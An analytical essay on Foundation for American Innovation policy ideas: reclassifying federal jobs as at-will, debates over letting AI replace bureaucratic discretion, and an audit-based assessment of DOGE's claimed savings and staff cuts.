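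On June 3, 2026, Trump ordered about 8,000 jobs into the new category. Agencies had one week to comply, according to *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026). The 8,000 jobs are at most 0.4% of the civilian workforce, far below the 50,000 employees, or 2%, that the Economic Policy Institute said the rule would let the administration move. The number may grow, because *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the department was looking for more jobs to convert in August.

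Opponents have challenged the policy in at least two lawsuits. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the order, argues that the category strips career employees of protections Congress gave them. FEDagent describes a second case, in Maryland. No court appears to have ruled on the category by early December 2026. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reports that in October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the Civil Service Reform Act usurps presidential power. That case, however, was about separate firings under Article II of the Constitution.

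The policy fits poorly with FAI's stated aim of accountability for performance, because an excellent scientist may lose the old protections that a careless clerk with no policy role keeps. The June order covered epidemiologists and other scientists, as Vergano (2026) reported in *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists*.

Hawickhorst's history is somewhat reassuring, because experts have kept their posts without strong legal protection before. George Uhler became head of the Steamboat Inspection Service in 1903 and stayed for nearly twenty years under both parties. But in Hawickhorst's account, politicians left experts like him alone because their agencies were so visibly useful, and later reformers broke up many of those agencies. Scientists who lose their legal protection now would not have such an agency to protect them.

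### Automating discretion

Hawickhorst wants to bring expert officials back, while Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, ask what would happen if AI could replace officials' judgment. They focus on discretion, officials' freedom to decide how a rule applies to a case. They distinguish between AI that simplifies data, AI that helps a person decide, and AI that decides alone. They would have let the AI of early 2025 decide alone only on clear, repetitive and fairly simple tasks. With AGI, they expect AI agents to handle most government decisions by default. For example, several agents could do a policy analyst's work by checking regulations, looking up case law and contacting outside parties, and a human administrator would then approve or reject the result.

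This could push a country out of the narrow corridor between an overbearing state and an ineffective one. Staying inside takes constant adjustment because government and society both keep trying to gain power. If a few people controlled an automated bureaucracy, they could direct all of it and enforce every minor rule. But a country can't stay in the corridor simply by refusing to automate its agencies, because if everyone else automated, the state could lose its authority through the overload Hammond warns of.

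The paper's best example in favour of automation is tax audits. Software at the Internal Revenue Service automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. This contributes to a high audit rate that falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues expect better AI to overlook harmless discrepancies and handle the complicated returns of the rich, but they report no trial of such a system.

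They propose several safeguards:

- privacy technology that lets an agency check one fact without seeing a person's whole record
- research into how AI models reach their outputs
- arrangements in which human administrators work with AI and keep oversight of it
- clear lines of responsibility to elected officials and the public
- experiments at small scale, to find problems and try out alternatives

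They also concede serious drawbacks. Nobody can punish an AI the way they can punish an official, and a model shared by many agencies could repeat the same harmful mistake in all of them. Its reasoning may remain opaque. AI agents may also lack the loyalty to the public that officials are supposed to have, and very few people could end up in control.

The safeguards are sensible but general. The paper doesn't specify which decisions a person must make, or how an administrator who has to approve thousands of recommendations a day could review them before signing.

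### Farrell and Shalizi's objection

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi answer the paper directly in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They accept that AI could make many bureaucratic processes more efficient and perhaps automate some completely. But they think the idea of replacing bureaucracy rests on a misunderstanding of what officials do.

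Officials often have to pursue goals that can't be measured on the same scale. The New Deal's main jobs agency, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Optimization can find the best way to pursue such goals only after someone has decided how much each one counts. Officials also coordinate by adjusting to one another at every level, not only by following orders from the top.

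Farrell and Shalizi also argue that developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in unusual cases. An official who meets such a case may rethink what the rule is for, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence.

The argument about goals holds however capable AI becomes, because it concerns who has the right to choose. The argument about unusual cases is less secure, because a model may do worse on rare cases than on common ones and still do better on both than an overworked official. The study that Farrell and Shalizi quote on algorithms and unusual cases also dates from 2019, before today's language models, though they argue that these models and any AI descended from them share the same limit. Bullock and colleagues assume the opposite, since AGI as they define it would match people on unusual cases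 too. Only tests on real cases could settle the disagreement.

### A benefits case with an unusual fact

A hypothetical food aid programme turns away anyone with an income above $2,000 a month. One applicant earns $1,500, but her bank statement also shows a deposit of $6,000. Her neighbours collected the money for her brother's funeral, and she paid it to the funeral home the next day. The rules have no provision for money that an applicant merely passes on.

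Simple software would add up the deposits and reject her. If one applicant in 1,000 were in a similar position, the software could be right 99.9% of the time and still be wrong about every such applicant, or 1,000 people in a million applications.

A good language model would probably flag the payment to the funeral home, so Bullock and colleagues' hope for more context-sensitive AI looks reasonable here. But if she had paid in cash, the file would contain no sign of the funeral, and the agency would learn about it only if somebody asked her. An AI agent could do so if the agency required it to contact people before rejecting them.

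Someone must then decide whether the money counts as income. Ignoring it gets food to a family in need, while counting it makes it harder for other applicants to hide income. AI can estimate how many people each choice would affect, but it can't determine how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful rejection. A caseworker would probably ask a supervisor, who might talk to the fraud investigators and then get the guidance changed. AI could help by finding similar cases in other offices and drafting the new guidance. An official who answers to elected leaders should still approve the guidance. Software could then apply it to all other applicants in the same position.

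The agency would also need a way to find cases that its software had missed. Suppose the software rejected 100,000 applications, including all 1,000 of these cases. Staff who re-examined 300 rejections at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would cost far less than having people approve every decision.

### What this means for FAI's proposals

The objection doesn't rule out the job survey, as long as OMB surveys tasks instead of whole jobs and separates finding facts from weighing goals. A caseworker's job might score high on exposure to AI because AI can read bank statements, even though someone still has to decide what counts as income. The objection doesn't rule out Hammond's plan to have AI search subpoenaed emails either, since lawyers would still judge what it found.

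His idea of using AI to track staff performance is less convincing. Farrell and Shalizi's essay describes how provincial officials in China manipulated statistics once their superiors began to judge them by measures such as economic growth. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation if senior officials rely on AI-written reports, because subordinates can shape the documents that the AI reads. A caseworker rated on the number of cases closed would have a reason to reject the funeral case and move on. If Congress takes up FAI's call for accountability, checking the quality of a random sample of decisions would measure performance better than counting decisions.

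Automation strengthens the case for Hawickhorst's proposals, because an agency needs people who know the subject to recognise odd cases and check the AI's work. His historical account also counts against the most ambitious idea in the paper Hammond co-wrote, a single vast AGI system that could complete all of an agency's tasks. The reformers Hawickhorst criticises wanted an organization chart that could expand or contract to do anything the government wanted, and he blames that design for driving out the experts.

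For decisions like the one about the funeral money, the case for replacing officials altogether fails, but the case for combining AI with human judgment, as Bullock and colleagues recommend, still holds. Such arrangements depend on officials being willing to report that a rule is producing bad results. Under Schedule Policy/Career, an agency can quickly dismiss a policy official for "subversion of presidential directives", a phrase the Economic Policy Institute quotes in its account of the rule. An official who fears that charge has a reason to keep quiet about the wrongful rejections.

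## FAI on the Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting and technology initiative, by executive order on January 20, 2025. The order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, as the US DOGE Service and added a temporary organization that would close on July 4, 2026. Agencies had to set up their own DOGE teams, generally with a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Elon Musk led the effort until late May 2025. Less than three months before the order, FAI had published a plan that addressed many of the same issues.

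### FAI's advice before DOGE began

FAI's October 2024 agenda asked the next president to carry out watchdogs' recommendations for cutting waste and fraud, use AI to streamline agencies, cut regulations, and send Congress bills that would save money and reform or end programmes whose legal authorization had lapsed. FAI thought the package could save hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It turned to the president because it believed Congress had put off hard decisions for decades. It conceded that better management could not fix a budget that had just run a $1.8 trillion deficit, and that doing so would take legislation on revenue and entitlement programmes.

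Dan Lips, then FAI's head of policy, turned the agenda into advice for DOGE's first 100 days. He published it in The Hill, and the House Budget Committee's *What a Trump-Musk Government Efficiency Department Should Do* (2024) contains long extracts. He wanted the administration to:

1. order agencies to act on more than 5,200 open recommendations from GAO and another 14,000 from agencies' inspectors general
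2. send Congress a bill covering the GAO recommendations that need a change in the law, such as a Medicare payment reform worth $141 billion over a decade
3. simplify regulations, partly by extending a 2020 health department project that used AI to find rules worth streamlining
4. have agencies plan for their staff to use AI
5. review the whole budget for duplicate or outdated programmes

The first step was the most practical, because auditors had already found the problems and proposed the fixes. The fifth needs more care, because a programme whose authorization has expired isn't necessarily wasteful. Lips noted that such programmes had received over $500 billion in one year, but Congress had voted to keep funding them.

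Lips expected Musk to want bigger reorganizations and cuts as well, and DOGE began with those. On February 14, 2025, OPM directed agencies to fire their probationary employees, about 200,000 recent hires without full job protection. According to Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025), one judge ruled that OPM had no power to fire other agencies' staff, and another ordered the reinstatement of 24,000 people. The administration appealed. The Department of Agriculture hurried to rehire employees it had fired who worked on bird flu.

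### Hammond's "DOGEmaxing"

Hammond explained his hopes for DOGE in *DOGEmaxing* (2025), a post that FAI published eight days after the executive order. He had long distrusted "starve the beast", the strategy of cutting taxes and sabotaging services so that government has to shrink. He argued that the size of government in a democracy depends mainly on what voters demand, and that starving it can make it bigger. Borrowing hides the cost of programmes, so voters ask for more of them. And when services work badly, governments add spending and regulation to make up for it. If a benefits office loses half its phone staff, its callers still need answers, and Congress may have to pay for a contractor and a complaints unit.

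Hammond therefore wanted to start by using software to improve core services. Once those services ran well, he thought, private platforms could take over some of the work of governing, much as Uber and Lyft had disrupted regulated taxi commissions. Competing platforms might use AI to track reputations and settle disputes. He had first made this case in a 2015 essay on Uber and Estonia, and he believed DOGE was finally putting the strategy into practice.

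DOGE mostly worked in the opposite order. In *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, Moynihan quotes an interview with Sahil Lavingia, a start-up founder who joined DOGE's team at Veterans Affairs. Under one version of the plan, Lavingia said, DOGE would "basically use software to plug holes" if half the government took the offer to resign. But he found that his new colleagues loved their jobs. Using software to fill gaps after staff have left is closer to the strategy Hammond rejected, because services get worse before any replacement works.

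The argument that better software will lead to private governance is also weaker than the taxi example suggests. A passenger pays for the ride and can switch to another app. Someone applying for food aid can't pay a private platform to decide the claim, and a factory that could choose its pollution regulator would choose a lenient one. Hammond seems less sure of this argument now. In his February 2026 interview with Forethought, he listed people drifting from public services to private ones among his worries. He doesn't appear to have published an overall verdict on DOGE's record.

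### Lips asks Congress to make it last

Lips (2025) told a House subcommittee in June 2025, in *Locking in the DOGE Cuts*, that taxpayers should welcome the administration's focus on efficiency. He cited DOGE's own estimates that it had saved $180 billion and cut federal regulations by 1.7 million words. He said DOGE had also shown how quickly a White House could place political staff inside agencies and carry out the president's priorities.

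Most of Lips's testimony was about Congress. President Reagan sent Congress more than 600 requests to cancel spending, worth nearly $43 billion, and it approved 36% of them. It never acted on the plan from President Obama's deficit commission. Lips wanted Congress to write into law the administration's new payment controls, which centralize oversight of payments in the Treasury and have agencies share more data to catch errors and fraud. He also asked it to act on watchdog recommendations, pass a government reform bill every year as it already does for defence, and strengthen Do Not Pay, which helps agencies avoid paying ineligible recipients.

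Lips was right that cuts need legislation to last. A later president can revoke an executive order. When an agency cancels a contract, it may be able to spend the money on something else, so taxpayers get it back only if Congress cancels the funding or provides less the following year. Lips also argued that working through Congress would give the public more say than leaving reform to the executive branch.

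By January 2026 FAI was addressing all its recommendations to Congress. In its new agenda, it credited the administration with making efficiency a priority but warned that executive action "is not enough". FAI went beyond Lips's testimony by asking for tighter controls on the roughly $1 trillion in federal money that states spend each year. It also asked for a review of $1.6 trillion that Congress had appropriated but agencies had not yet committed, much of which it thought the Treasury could recover. Its two examples, unspent pandemic relief and broadband grants that states had not applied for, come to about $43 billion, or less than 3% of the $1.6 trillion.

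The 2026 agenda also shows that little had come of Lips's first piece of advice. In November 2024 he counted about 19,200 open recommendations from GAO and the inspectors general. Fourteen months later FAI counted more than 18,000. Watchdogs keep adding new recommendations, so agencies may have closed many old ones, but the list did not shrink noticeably during DOGE's first year.

### Three figures that don't add up to a saving

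FAI's claim that efficiency could save hundreds of billions of dollars relies heavily on three figures.

| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $233 billion to $521 billion | GAO's estimate of federal losses to fraud, which involves deliberate deception | Each year |
| $162 billion | Agencies' own estimates of improper payments: payments they should not have made, made in the wrong amount or could not properly document | Fiscal 2024 |
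| $106 billion to $208 billion | The financial benefits GAO expects from carrying out its open recommendations | A total, not a yearly rate |

Adding the three figures would give between $501 billion and $891 billion, but the same money can appear in all of them. Suppose a thief uses a stolen identity to collect $10,000 in unemployment benefits, and GAO has already recommended the identity check that would have stopped him. The $10,000 is a fraud loss, an improper payment and a possible benefit of GAO's recommendation, so adding the figures would count it three times. The figures also leave out different things. A clerk's honest mistake is an improper payment but not fraud, and an agency's estimate of improper payments may miss fraud that nobody notices.

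These losses also do not convert directly into savings. Of the $162 billion, $135 billion was overpayments. The rest includes payments that were too small, and correcting them would cost money. If new controls stopped half of the overpayments, which would be a great success, the government would save $67.5 billion a year before paying for the controls. That is a large sum but less than 4% of the 2024 deficit.

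Politicians often describe these figures carelessly. The House Budget Committee described the $236 billion in improper payments in 2023 as money sent to ineligible recipients, but the total also includes payments to eligible people if the amount is wrong or the paperwork is missing. The total fell by almost a third in 2024, before DOGE existed, so a future drop would not prove that DOGE's controls had worked.

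### What auditors found in DOGE's savings

Musk's team began with a savings target of $2 trillion, then lowered it to $1 trillion and later to $150 billion. DOGE's final claim was $215 billion in savings. About $110 billion of this came from contracts, grants and leases listed on its Wall of Receipts web page. The other $105 billion came from categories such as workforce reductions and regulatory savings, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *DOGE's Wall of Receipts Doesn't Add Up*.

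Six days before Lips testified, Brookings cited an Associated Press finding that nearly 40% of DOGE's listed savings were bogus. Lips made clear that the $180 billion was DOGE's estimate, but he didn't warn the subcommittee that it might be unreliable.

GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) is the most thorough check of the listed items. DOGE said it calculated savings by subtracting what an agency had committed to a contract so far from the most it could ever spend on that contract. The difference is a saving only if the agency would have spent it and doesn't now spend it elsewhere. Even so, GAO could match only 27.5% of the claimed contract savings to DOGE's stated method.

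GAO examined in detail 21 contracts at the defence and health departments on which DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings. The agencies had released $77.8 million from the contracts, about 1% of that, though lower spending limits might avoid some costs later. In the worst example, DOGE claimed $1.7 billion for a military health IT contract that it had agreed to leave alone. On another contract it claimed more than $28 million, but the Air Force then extended the work by six months and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract to finish it.

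The 21 contracts don't represent the whole list, so the 1% can't be applied to all $61 billion in claimed contract savings. DOGE also understated some savings. It claimed nothing for a pandemic testing contract from which the health department recovered about $50 million. For grants, GAO could not verify the method behind 96% of the claimed savings. It found that ended leases saved $31.8 million before moving costs and termination fees, compared with the $113 million on DOGE's page.

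GAO therefore can't say how much DOGE saved. But the government committed about $2.04 trillion to contracts, grants and leases in fiscal 2025, roughly 3.5% more than the year before. NPR's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda* (2025) reported that total federal debt grew by more than $2.2 trillion over the same year. Boehm's *Why DOGE Mattered* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, credited DOGE with showing politicians that they needn't fear cuts, but even it concluded that DOGE had not meaningfully reduced spending.

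FAI could fairly argue that these findings support its original advice to start from GAO's work. But DOGE did not reply to GAO's requests for interviews and information.

### Staff, technology and AI

DOGE pushed AI into agencies while cutting their staff. WIRED's *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* describes a chatbot for GSA employees, AI tools for reviewing housing regulations, and AutoRIF, software meant to automate firing. The recruiter's project aimed to have AI agents do the work of 70,000 people, which experts considered difficult if not impossible. The chatbot fits Hammond's 2023 aim of making staff more productive, but AutoRIF and the plan for agents do not.

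The staff cuts also bear on Hammond's argument about throughput. Federal jobs in permitting, the approval of projects such as power lines, have fallen by 20% to 30% since the start of 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Government Capacity*. If each job handled the same share of the work, each remaining employee would have to process 25% to 43% more cases to maintain the old volume. AI might make that possible, but the gain would only replace lost capacity and leave none for the extra applications he expects.

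In January 2026 Brookings argued that DOGE had probably made it harder for agencies to adopt AI. The Biden administration had projected 750 new AI-related hires by September 2025, and many of those hired recently were still on probation when the firings began. They were among the easiest to dismiss as the workforce shrank by about 250,000. The administration also eliminated 18F, a digital services team inside GSA, and a project to let people file their taxes directly with the government stopped.

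Brookings also criticizes DOGE's handling of data, and this criticism bears most directly on FAI's own plans. Several courts found that DOGE staff had looked at private records without being able to explain why they needed them. Brookings expects agencies to be warier of linking their data in future, and Lips's payment controls depend on such links. To stop a payment to someone who has died, for example, the paying agency must be able to check another agency's death records.

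FAI's best reply is that the number of AI uses agencies report kept growing in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) cites the latest federal inventory to show how fast agencies are automating. Brookings grants that DOGE proved quick data sharing was possible. But the inventory can't show how many uses there would have been if the technologists had stayed, and it counts a pilot the same as a finished system. The loss of skilled people is the best-supported part of Brookings' case. Brookings also claims, drawing on interviews, that linking AI to job cuts made staff warier, but that effect is harder to measure.

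In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government* (2025), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier worry that DOGE has given AI in government a bad name. They blame the aims of the people in charge, not the technology. In their alternative, the Digital Service would have coordinated existing AI projects, and agencies would have published how each one protected civil rights. AI could, for example, have done a first review of disability benefit files. About 30,000 Americans die each year waiting for a decision on those benefits.

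FAI can largely accept this, because its AI proposals came before DOGE and don't depend on it. The two sides would still disagree about deregulation. DOGE planned to use an AI tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. FAI also wants AI to look for outdated rules, but a goal of removing half of all rules assumes the result of the review in advance.

The administration's firing of inspectors general is a bigger difficulty for FAI. Sanders and Schneier want independent inspectors to enforce ethical standards for AI. Lips told Congress about the inspectors general's 14,000 open recommendations but did not mention the firings. FAI's plan relies on inspectors general to find waste, so FAI has as much reason as Sanders and Schneier to defend their independence.

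### Farrell on the ideas behind DOGE

Henry Farrell, whose work with Cosma Shalizi disputes the idea that AI can replace bureaucracy, also argues that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE. He names "DOGEmaxing" as part of this thinking in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter. By this reasoning, if officials exist to carry out the leader's programme and AGI will soon be able to do their work, replacing them looks like an obvious improvement. Farrell adds that such ideas were influenced by the neo-reactionary writer Nick Land, even where their authors don't share all his views.

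Some people connected DOGE with AI in this way at the time. UnHerd's *What's the point of DOGE?* (2025) quotes an observer who says DOGE's supporters believe government is too cumbersome to use AI until someone strips it down and rebuilds it. This is a second-hand account of their motives, though, and doesn't show that the idea caused any particular cut. Farrell himself says that there were many overlapping causes, and that he would be surprised if the budget director, Russell Vought, had been reading neo-reactionary manifestos online.

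Hammond himself has a good defence. He published his post after Trump had created DOGE, and he traces the post's argument to his 2015 essay and libertarian economics, without mentioning Land. He also wanted services to improve before government shrank, but he presented DOGE as fulfilling his strategy before it had improved any service.

Farrell's most useful point is that people often confuse two kinds of reform. In the first, which he associates with DOGE, officials should answer mainly to their leaders, and AI helps overcome officials' inertia or resistance. The second gives officials more freedom to do what is obviously needed, work with colleagues elsewhere and respond to the public. Both may use the same software. For example, a minister could use a system that summarizes every case in an office to find disobedient staff, and a caseworker could use it to show that a rule is failing.

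FAI's staff fall on both sides. Lips's praise for placing political staff in agencies and Hammond's idea of monitoring officials with AI belong with the first kind, while Hawickhorst's expert bureaus belong with the second. FAI's best reply to Farrell is that voters elect presidents to change policy, and officials who trust their own judgment too much can block what voters chose.

That reply doesn't justify everything DOGE did, because officials must also obey the law. Congress set out the work of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in statute. Brookings describes how DOGE fired the agency's staff and cut off their computers without asking Congress to repeal anything. An official who refused to help would have disobeyed the president but defended an earlier decision by elected lawmakers. Lips's proposal to put reforms into law avoids this conflict, because the president and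 the officials would then follow the same law.

### What remains of DOGE

DOGE faded before its official end. In November 2025, Reason's *A Dirge for DOGE* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that DOGE no longer existed, based on an interview with OPM's director, Scott Kupor. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reported that the temporary organization closed on schedule on July 4, 2026, having fallen far short of its original goals. Its savings page was still online three days later. The executive order set no end date for the wider US DOGE Service, and in August GAO recommended that the service disclose the page's known errors and limits. The service didn't comment.

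Many of the cuts have outlasted the organization. The workforce is smaller, and the State Department has absorbed what was left of USAID. By mid-2025, some of the staff Musk brought in had moved into permanent positions at agencies, where cabinet secretaries were pursuing their own cuts. Other measures did not last. DOGE listed 679 leases for termination in March 2025 and later removed 415 of them from the list. In at least one case, the landlord refused to take back the termination notice, and the government had to sign a new lease that cost over $1.5 million more a year.
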